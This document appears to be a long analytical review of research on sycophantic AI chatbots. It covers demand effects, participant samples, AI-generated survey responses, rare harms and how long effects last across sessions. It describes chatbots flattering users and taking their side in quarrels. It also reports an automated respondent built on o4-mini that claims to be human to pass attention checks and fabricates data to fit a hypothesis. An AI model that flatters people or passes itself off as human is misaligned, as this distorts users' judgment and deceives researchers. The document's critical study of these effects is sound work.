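The same steps give a d of 0.63 for feeling in the right.

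Each published demand figure is the gap, within one group, between people pushed to respond higher and people pushed to respond lower. A comparison of two AIs has two groups, and demand can distort both. If expectations push people up as easily as down, demand can shift each group by half of its gap, for a total distortion equal to the published figure. The worst case is twice as large, because each group might already have moved across its whole gap. The next table subtracts each of these amounts separately from the effects in the live study, using the average figures from de Quidt and colleagues. A negative number means that demand could explain more than the whole effect.

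| Assumed demand | Largest distortion (d) | Left of the repair effect (0.26) | Left of the effect on feeling in the right (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, equal pushes | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Weak, worst case | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Strong, equal pushes | 0.60 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Strong, worst case | 1.20 | −0.94 | −0.57 |

Under weak demand, the effect on feeling in the right remains clear. The effect on repair is halved with equal pushes, leaving an interval of about −0.03 to 0.50 points, which just includes zero, and it disappears in the worst case. Neither effect is sure to remain under strong demand.

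Weak demand, where researchers state what they expect, is probably a better guide than strong demand, where they ask participants for a favour, because nobody in the live study asked for one. De Quidt and colleagues argue that even a statement of what researchers expect tells participants more than the hints in a typical study do. An AI that takes sides for eight turns is an unusually obvious hint, but it gives an opinion about a quarrel without telling participants what the researchers want.

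The figures may not transfer well to ratings, though, because they come from tasks such as investing and sharing money. Participants lose no money by changing a rating, which might make ratings more sensitive to demand. Evidence from the unpaid typing task is mixed, since participants hardly responded to weak demand but responded to strong demand more than in most other tasks.

Mummolo and Peterson's data provide a second, rougher check. People who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment showed a slightly larger effect in the next, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate an average effect by at most about three percent of the response scale. On a scale from 1 to 7 that is 0.18 points, which would leave a repair effect of 0.31, with the lower end of its interval just above zero.

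Demand could also have made the effects look smaller than they are. A participant who notices the flattery may decide that the study is testing whether they can resist it. Orne suspected that when a hypothesis is too obvious, people try so hard to be honest that they end up biased the other way. On the available evidence, sycophantic and critical AIs do leave people with different views of who was right, and demand probably accounts for only part of the difference. The effect on repair is so small that demand can't be ruled out as the explanation.

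### Reducing or measuring demand

A cover story gives participants a different idea of what the study is about. Mummolo and Peterson mention an experiment on racial attitudes that its author presented as a study of "people and places in the news". Researchers studying sycophancy could say they are testing how easy chatbots are to read. Some participants would not believe this (one of Orne's said, "Psychologists always lie!"). The cover story would draw attention away from the final questions about the quarrel, but it would not hide the AI's stance.

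Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. Orne advised starting with an open question, refusing "I don't know" as an answer, and asking about specifics only much later. He warned of a "pact of ignorance" in which neither side presses the matter, because participants suspect that knowing too much will disqualify them and researchers don't want to lose their data. It helps if the interviewer doesn't know how the participant answered earlier. Even honest guesses are hard to interpret, because someone who has just rated themselves blameless may work out the hypothesis from their own answer.

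For this reason, it is risky to compare people who guessed the hypothesis with people who didn't within the same experiment. To avoid the problem, Mummolo and Peterson sorted people by their guesses about an earlier experiment.

Researchers could also measure the outcome separately from the chat, by sending the same people an apparently unrelated survey about family life a week later, with a question about the sister among many others. Few participants would connect the survey with the chatbot, so most would have little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers expected. A difference between the groups would be strong evidence of persuasion, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret, because a real effect might have faded by then. The researchers would also have to conceal the survey's link to the earlier study and explain it afterwards.

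The most informative remedy is to add deliberate demand treatments to a sycophancy experiment, using messages that work against the hypothesis. Researchers would tell some users of the sycophantic AI that they expect people to become more willing to reconcile, and some users of the critical AI that they expect people to become less willing. If the sycophantic group were still less willing than the critical group, weak demand could not explain the result. If the remaining effect were 0.13, as in the first row of the table, the researchers would need about 930 people in each of these two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it.

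A simpler version gives everyone the same message, so that both groups hold the same belief about what the researchers want. This removes the distortion if people fully accept the message and both groups respond to it equally.

Finally, researchers can measure choices that participants would be reluctant to make just to please them, such as the paid choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Money does not eliminate the problem, since many of the participants who responded to strong demand had money at stake. But participants may not value pleasing the researchers much. In the typing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that being certain the researchers wanted more effort had about the same effect as adding 0.2 cents to the basic rate of one cent per 100 points. Sending a sister a real apology requires swallowing some pride, which is much harder than giving up a fraction of a cent,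 so participants are unlikely to do it just to help a study.

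## Who takes part in the studies

Many participants in the sycophancy experiments regularly take part in studies for money on platforms such as Prolific. Conlon and Schwardmann, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain all used Prolific. People who ask a chatbot for advice on a personal problem, such as whether to forgive a sister, may differ from these participants and may react differently to sycophancy.

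### How platforms find participants

People join Prolific by signing up to a waitlist, accepting an invitation and passing a verification check, according to the company's *Get paid to change the world*. They can then choose from new studies as they appear. Prolific sets minimum pay at $8 an hour and recommends $12, according to its *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*. Places go mainly to whoever takes them first, which favors people who check the site often.

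Researchers can also ask Prolific for a "representative" sample of the United States or the United Kingdom. The standard version matches census figures on age, sex and a simplified measure of ethnicity. Prolific fills a separate quota for each of the 50 combinations of five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups. The company acknowledges that the sample may not match the country in other ways, and says it plans to add education and socio-economic status. The standard version has no quotas for loneliness, health or use of AI.

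Conlon and Schwardmann recruited a sample of this kind and compared it with US adults.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann's sample | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Women | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 61.6% | 59.9% |
| Four-year degree or more | 58.7% | 33.6% |

The sample is close to the population on sex and ethnicity but differs greatly on education, which had no quota. It is also younger than the population, even though age had a quota. One likely reason is that Prolific's top age bracket is 55 and over, so a 57-year-old can fill the place of an 80-year-old.

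Ibrahim and colleagues used quotas for age, gender and ethnicity in their three-week trial, but balanced only gender in their other four main studies. Cheng and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States, about 54% of them women.

US adults may be the wrong target population, because the claims about sycophancy concern people who take personal problems to chatbots. There is no census of those people against which to match a sample. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. That familiarity may be an advantage in a study of chatbot users. It also means that many participants have already had months or years of contact with agreeable AI, so an experiment measures only the effect of a little additional exposure.

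### When an unrepresentative sample misleads

An unusual sample biases the estimate of an effect only if the effect varies with some trait and the sample has too many or too few people with that trait.

Suppose sycophancy raises people's sense of being in the right by 0.4 points if they have a degree and by 1.0 point if they don't. These effects are invented, but the shares of graduates below come from the table.

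sample: 0.587 × 0.4 + 0.413 × 1.0 ≈ 0.65

US adults: 0.336 × 0.4 + 0.664 × 1.0 ≈ 0.80

The experiment would understate the effect on US adults by about 0.15 points. The error is the difference in the share of graduates multiplied by the difference in effects:

(0.587 − 0.336) × (0.4 − 1.0) ≈ −0.15

If sycophancy changed both groups' ratings by the same amount, the second bracket would be zero and the extra graduates would not bias the estimate, even if graduates always rated themselves as less in the right than other people did.

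Researchers who know the effect in each group can correct the error by weighting each group by its share of the population. They can only do this for traits they measured, and only if enough people with each trait took part. Weighting can't show how people who never join a research platform would react.

It is hard to guess which way participants' familiarity with AI biases the results. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their AI drew decisions closer together, and that this effect was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02). A sample full of regular users would therefore make chatbots look more benign than they are for occasional users. But in one of the vignette studies by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy had a larger effect on people's sense of being in the right when they had positive attitudes towards AI. If regular users tend to have such attitudes, the same kind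 of sample would make chatbots look worse than they are for occasional users.

### Looking for people who react more strongly

Both main research teams looked for moderators, which are traits that change the size of an effect, and mostly found none. Cheng and colleagues tested demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. The notable moderators they found were positive attitudes to AI and a belief that the adviser was objective. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects in their three-week trial were concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice.

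Cheng and colleagues infer that "almost anyone can be susceptible" to sycophantic AI, not only people who were already vulnerable. Their results suggest that the average effect isn't confined to groups such as young men or people who dislike conflict. But a test for moderators can easily miss a small group that reacts much more strongly than everyone else.

The calculation below shows how large a difference the live study by Cheng and colleagues could have detected. If a group makes up a share p of N participants, and half of the group gets each AI, then the smallest difference in effects that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

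2.8 × 2σ / √(N × p × (1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. For feeling in the right, σ was about 1.6, and N was 800.

| Share of participants in the group | Number of people | Detectable difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 80 | 1.1 points |
| 2% | 16 | 2.3 points |

The average effect was 1.03 points. The study could reliably detect a group of 10% only if that group reacted about twice as strongly as everyone else. A group of 2% would need an effect of more than three points, which is hardly possible on this scale. People who talked to the critical AI averaged about 4.2, so even a group that the sycophantic AI pushed all the way to 7 would differ by only 2.8 points.

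Treating a trait as a continuous score, as researchers often do with agreeableness, helps if the effect grows steadily with the score, but much less if the effect jumps at the far end, where there are few people. Researchers also have to think of the trait beforehand. None of the moderators named in the two papers is a psychiatric diagnosis.

Ibrahim and colleagues' statement that sycophancy can have lasting effects "even on the median user" has a similar problem. They base it on differences between group averages and on the null moderator tests. The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction, for example, could mean that everyone who used the sycophantic AI was slightly less satisfied, or that a tenth of them were 1.9 points less satisfied and the rest were unaffected, in which case the median user would hardly have changed. Comparing the spread of answers in the two groups would help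 distinguish these possibilities.

### Practised and careless participants

People on research platforms can be very experienced at taking part in studies. For a second part of their study, Sehgal and colleagues obtained the Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Between December 2022 and February 2026, these workers completed 712,930 eligible submissions, or about 1,750 each. Someone with that much experience has probably seen an attention check, and perhaps an experiment in which a chatbot tries to change their mind. They may guess what a sycophancy study is about more easily than an ordinary user would.

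Researchers screen out inattentive people with questions that anyone reading carefully will get right. Conlon and Schwardmann removed 13.6% of recruits this way before the tasks began. Because this happened before anyone was assigned to an AI, it cannot have made the groups differ. But it restricts the results to people who read carefully, and someone who skims a chatbot's answer may take in the compliment and miss the caveats.

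Dishonest participants can be harder to catch than careless ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by Litman, who found people trading Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts and concluded that apparent bots are often people abroad with poor English. Such a person could click through a survey but would struggle to discuss a family quarrel for eight turns.

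### Answers written by AI

Attention checks don't reliably screen out AI respondents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an automated respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. The program gives each simulated respondent an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI, it typed 17 every time. Westwood also found that the program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data confirming it, which would be an automated version of the demand effects discussed above.

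Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that verifies identities and tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also want researchers to distinguish AI agents that answer entire surveys from people who get help with a question or two. One of the paper's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

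Recent measurements suggest that fully automated respondents are still rare on the better platforms. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 participants from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and had not let outside researchers use its detection tool. Westwood says this means nobody can verify the result.

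In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published tests for detecting AI agents and tried them on 211 people in person. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five most effective tests. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than in person, but 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Only one agent passed every test its designer tried to beat, and that designer knew the tests in advance. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

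Some participants consult a chatbot about some of their answers, which is a separate problem. Sehgal and colleagues compared the Prolific records of 408 workers with the workers' ChatGPT histories. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. The researchers running the Prolific studies almost always paid for the assisted work. They approved it in all 60 cases with a payment decision where the instructions had visibly prohibited AI. The 1.0% may be too low, since most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect.

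Studies of particular tasks have found much higher rates. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), Lin puts reported use at nearly a third for text-heavy online work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, though people also copy and paste for reasons other than using an LLM. These figures and the 1.0% can all be right if people mostly seek help with writing.

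### What AI answers would do to a chat study

Live-chat studies require a lot of writing, are fairly long and often pay decently. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used AI assistance more in longer and better-paid studies. A participant who pastes the AI's messages into ChatGPT and pastes back the replies may read little of either, so the sycophancy has less chance to influence them and the measured effect shrinks. Participants may also invent the quarrel they discuss with the AI, in which case there is no real person for them to apologise to.

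Final ratings aren't safe either. More than half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved AI help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. If an agent completes the whole study, it could make the effect look larger by giving whatever answers the hypothesis seems to require:

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people + c × difference among agents

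Here c is the share of participants who are agents. In an extreme case, c is 6%, everyone who failed a test on Prolific was an agent, and the agents gave the highest possible rating in one group and the lowest in the other. The study would then report a difference of 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 points even if sycophancy had no effect on people. If c were 1%, the difference would be 0.06 points. Both figures are smaller than the live study's effects on repair (0.49) and on feeling in the right (1.03), so agents at the rates measured on Prolific could not have produced either result by themselves. This reassurance does not extend to studies on Mechanical Turk.

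Researchers can reduce the risk by recording typing and pasting during the chat and asking participants about a detail the AI mentioned. They should treat both groups alike, because removing more suspected cheats from one group than from the other could itself create a difference between them.

### Rare and severe harm

The most alarming reports about sycophantic chatbots involve delusions and suicide. Experiments with ordinary samples are far too small to rule out such harm.

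If a harm strikes a proportion r of users, the probability that none of n participants suffers it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n. Suppose that nobody among the 1,364 people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had suffered a psychotic episode. The upper limit would be

3 / 1,364 ≈ 0.22%

Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. A rate of 0.22% among them would be about two million people.

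Even this limit is too low, because only one of the trial's four groups used the sycophantic AI. If the groups were of equal size, that group had about 341 people, which raises the limit to 0.88%, or nearly eight million users. The true number could still be zero, but the trial can't rule out one as high as this limit. The limit also assumes that ChatGPT's users resemble the participants in vulnerability and exposure.

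Researchers would need about 300,000 people using the sycophantic AI, with no cases among them, to bring the limit down to one in 100,000. But some people in a group that size would have a psychotic episode anyway, so the researchers would have to compare rates between groups. They would need roughly 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

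Research ethics widens the gap. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to minimise risk, and a review board would probably not allow researchers to assign someone in a manic episode to an AI that endorses all their plans. Ibrahim and colleagues name no exclusions for mental illness, only for failed attention checks and impossibly fast completion. But a person in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a three-week study and complete its 12 sessions.

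### People missing from the experiments

Most evidence about people at greater risk comes from studies that can't estimate how often chatbots harm them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and six contained verbal or behavioural rituals. Such logs show how a chatbot responded to delusional ideas, but with no comparison group, they can't show whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

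*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, reports that few estimates exist of how many clinical patients use chatbots for their mental health. It also cites OpenAI data showing signs of severe distress in more than a million ChatGPT users. These data confirm that chatbot users include many people whom the experiments barely reach, but they do not show that the chatbot caused the distress.

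Children are also missing from the main experiments because Prolific's youngest age bracket starts at 18. Yet about two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a survey cited in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026). The same report cites a survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help.

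One experiment with minors comes fairly close to testing the effects of sycophancy. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used warm language and promised always to be there. In the other, it was supportive but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings. The children more often preferred the warm chatbot and rated their emotional closeness to it higher, at an average of 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the other. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety.

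This suggests the children who most like a warm chatbot may also have the fewest people to contradict it. But both chatbots encouraged the pupil to speak to the group, so the experiment varied warmth, not sycophancy. The children also only read the conversations, and their liking a chatbot doesn't show whether it would harm them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found accounts of comfort, dependence and disrupted schoolwork in 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. People with little to report are less likely to post, so these accounts can't show how common such experiences are.

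There is even less evidence from other cultures. The main experiments on quarrels and personal advice recruited participants in the United States, and the large trials by Luettgau and colleagues recruited them in the United Kingdom. The United States has about 340 million people, so most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users must live elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect American social norms, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that effects elsewhere could differ in size or even direction. For example, where people apologise to older relatives regardless of fault, a chatbot telling them they were right might not make them much less likely to apologise. A chatbot might also be the only adviser people have in places where they rarely discuss family trouble with outsiders.

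## One session and repeated use

Most participants use the AI once and answer questions a few minutes later. A regular user may use a chatbot several times a week for years. Whether the results apply to that user depends on what happens to the effect after the first chat.

### Four paths after one chat

An effect can fade once the person stops using the AI. For example, someone who felt blameless about a quarrel on Monday may see both sides by Friday. It can also persist, so that the person still feels blameless a month later without having used the AI again. With repeated use, the effect can accumulate with each chat, or people can habituate, responding less to each chat as they get used to the AI.

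The numbers in this table are invented. They show how much more strongly people feel they are in the right with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one, on a seven-point scale.

| Path | After the first chat | A month later, with no more chats | After a twelfth chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Persisting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accumulating | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Habituation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

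All four rows start with the same number, the only one a standard experiment measures. Researchers have to follow up with people who have stopped using the AI to tell whether an effect fades or persists, and have people keep using it to tell accumulation from habituation. An effect can also combine paths, for example by building up over months of use and disappearing within weeks of stopping.

Fading limits accumulation. Suppose that each chat adds an effect δ, and that a share r of whatever has built up remains by the next chat. After n chats the total is

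δ(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = δ(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If half of the effect remains by the next chat (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2δ. If 90% remains, the total reaches 7.2δ after 12 chats. The value of r depends on the time between chats, so an effect that disappears within a month could still build up in someone who uses a chatbot every day. Habituation would shrink δ itself.

### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

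For some time, the best-known evidence that one AI conversation can have a lasting effect came from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, while a control group chatted with the AI about something neutral. In the first of two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers contacted the same people 10 days and two months later and found no significant change since the end of the chat. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their old beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

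Some of the exact figures are now out of date. In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment, the only one with the two follow-ups. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop remained two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, but it does not mention whether they also reproduced the two-month follow-up.

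Later research suggests that this degree of persistence is unusual. In the first study of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o tried to persuade UK adults to adopt a position on a political issue, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after one conversation. They found that 14% of the effect remained, which was small but statistically significant. They also found that an AI could raise more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later they could not detect an effect on whether people made a new donation.

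Effects on feelings can fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while a control group debated cats and dogs with an AI. The first group felt warmer towards Republicans than the control group immediately afterwards (d = 0.46), but a week later the difference was 0.05 and no longer significant. When the researchers pooled this experiment with an earlier one, a small effect of 0.12 remained after a week.

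That result shows how an effect that fades after one chat could still accumulate over repeated chats. About 11% of the effect remained after the week. If it faded by the same proportion each day, about 53% would remain after two days. By the formula above, a chat every other day would then build up to roughly twice the effect of a single chat. This calculation assumes that the tenth chat has as much influence as the first, which may well be false.

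In other experiments, the effect hardly faded. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people who had a reflective conversation with an AI became more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. However, even with 400 participants, the margin of error was wide enough that about half of the effect could have been lost. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to an AI that reasoned either from duties or from consequences. Two weeks later, the shift towards duty-based judgements had partly faded, while the shift towards consequence-based judgements showed no significant decline. The consequences group had only 64 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

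*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger shift two weeks after the chat than immediately after it. Its index of how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 to 0.158. But the index also rose in the neutral condition, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between conditions, which is the part the chatbot's arguments can explain, rose only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 people, an increase that small is not evidence that the effect grew over the two weeks.

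The table compares the studies that allow a rough estimate of how much of an effect was left.

| Study | Outcome | Time since the chat | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 11% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
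| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The effect of one conversation can last for weeks, but the share that remains varies too much to predict for a new outcome. None of these experiments tested sycophancy. Most of the AIs gave people information or arguments they had not considered, whereas a sycophantic AI mostly tells them what they already half believe. The effect of sycophancy might last longer because it fits the person's other beliefs, or fade sooner because the person has learned nothing new. Cheng and colleagues did not contact their participants again, so it is unknown which happens when people discuss a quarrel with a sycophantic AI.

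The effect of a session also depends on what people encounter afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but that a later correction reversed the rise. Someone whose chatbot has taken their side against their sister may get a similar correction from their mother that evening, but not if they talk only to the chatbot.

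Researchers can also mistake the persistence of individual changes in belief for a lasting effect of the conversation. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories about a recent political assassination. In one analysis, the immediate changes in belief tended to persist for a month. The researchers note that this is not a causal effect, because they randomly assigned people to conversations, not to changes in belief. They think other explanations are unlikely, since they took the first two measurements only minutes apart. Comparing the groups as assigned gives safer evidence. A month later, people who had talked to the debunking AI scored 3.3 points lower out of 100 on general conspiracy beliefs (d = 0.14), with an interval that only just excluded zero.

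### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a sycophantic AI repeatedly, which the quarrel studies did not. They recruited 1,400 Americans, 1,364 of whom are in the reported sample, and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or to no AI. People in the three AI groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, each lasting between 7 and 20 turns. The fourth group only filled in surveys at the beginning and the end.

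The trial had four main outcomes: how understood people felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, how favourably they saw themselves, and how inclined they were to take personal problems to their AI rather than to friends and family. Only the last differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. In the sycophantic group, the preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

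People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. They did not feel significantly less understood by other people (d = −0.08).

The outcomes followed different patterns over time. The difference in where people would go for advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but was not reported to grow. Certainty and mood after each chat stayed flat or declined slightly. The only session measure that rose was how understood people felt by the AI, and it rose faster with the sycophantic version. This is some evidence that effects accumulate, but not that people become ever surer of themselves, which is the outcome that worries critics most.

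The finding about social satisfaction needs the most caution. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, so it was not one of the four outcomes in their main predictions. They corrected for comparing the sycophantic AI with several other groups, but that correction does not account for testing many outcomes. If researchers tested ten unrelated outcomes on which the AI had no effect, they would have a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual p = 0.05 threshold. The finding is a good reason to run another trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

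The satisfaction result also lacks a comparison with no AI, because Ibrahim and colleagues say they measured satisfaction during the three weeks, when the group without AI was not filling in surveys. The neutral AI may have made people more satisfied.

The researchers attribute the fall in satisfaction to sycophantic AI raising the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised which AI participants used, not the size of the gap. A participant whose friends were distant that month might have felt less understood by them and less satisfied for that reason alone.

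Ibrahim and colleagues chose conversation topics that all involved possibly unwise behaviour, because uncritical validation could do real damage in such cases. That makes sense for a first test, but ordinary users also ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so three weeks of normal use would probably include much less unwarranted approval.

The researchers had preregistered a plan to adjust every main outcome for its starting level. They did not do this for the result on advice because the first survey had asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's assigned chatbot. Including the earlier answers led to the same conclusion, and random assignment makes the comparison fair either way. But because the wording changed, the 0.37 points are a difference between groups, not a measured change in the same people. People may also have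 become keener to consult this particular pleasant chatbot without becoming keener on AI in general.

Dropout is a smaller problem. In the AI groups, 15.7% of people did not finish all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers followed intention-to-treat principles, comparing people by assigned group whether or not they completed every session. Similar dropout rates don't guarantee that similar people left each group. But even if the researchers had no satisfaction ratings from the 15.7%, the dropouts from the sycophantic group would have to be about one point more satisfied than those from the neutral group to cancel the 0.19-point difference among everyone else. A difference of that size, around one standard deviation in the opposite direction, is unlikely.

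The AI in the trial also kept no memory of earlier conversations, but participants still felt increasingly understood by it. A commercial chatbot that can remember past conversations and follow up on them might have a stronger effect, although two other trials, described below, give little support to the idea that memory matters much.

Ibrahim and colleagues report no measurements taken after people stopped using the AI. The trial therefore shows that some differences continue while people keep talking to a sycophantic chatbot, but not whether any would last a month after they stopped.

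### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, which enrolled 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers varied how much the AI tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion, talking about its own supposed experiences and showing an interest in the user.

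They did not write five different prompts. They took Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and found a direction, v, in the numbers the model computes internally that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activations, h:

h′ = h + λv

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is at its warmest at λ = 1, and is at its most formal at λ = −1. Each participant had one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) throughout. The researchers chose this method partly because users can talk a prompted model out of its role, and this was much harder with the steered model. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

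In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so people got used to the warmth and came to like the less warm AI more. An experiment with one session would have found a gap nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

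Attachment, by contrast, rose in all groups. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew slightly faster the more relationship-seeking the AI was, and was about 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the description suggests. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. In earlier weeks, "finished" meant only until Monday, so people may have understood the question differently at the end. The extra growth with relationship-seeking AI was also only just significant (p = 0.045). People felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. Ibrahim and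 colleagues found the opposite with sycophantic AI. The trials used different models, questions and kinds of warmth, and nothing in either trial explains the conflict.

To measure behavior as well as ratings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing. 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9).

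Some of those goodbyes may have been politeness or curiosity, so Kirk and colleagues compared the 44% with a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and received the same offer. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% of the one-session group said goodbye. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Although both samples came from the same pool, people willing to sign up for a month of daily chats, and to stay until the last day, may have been fonder of chatbots to begin with.

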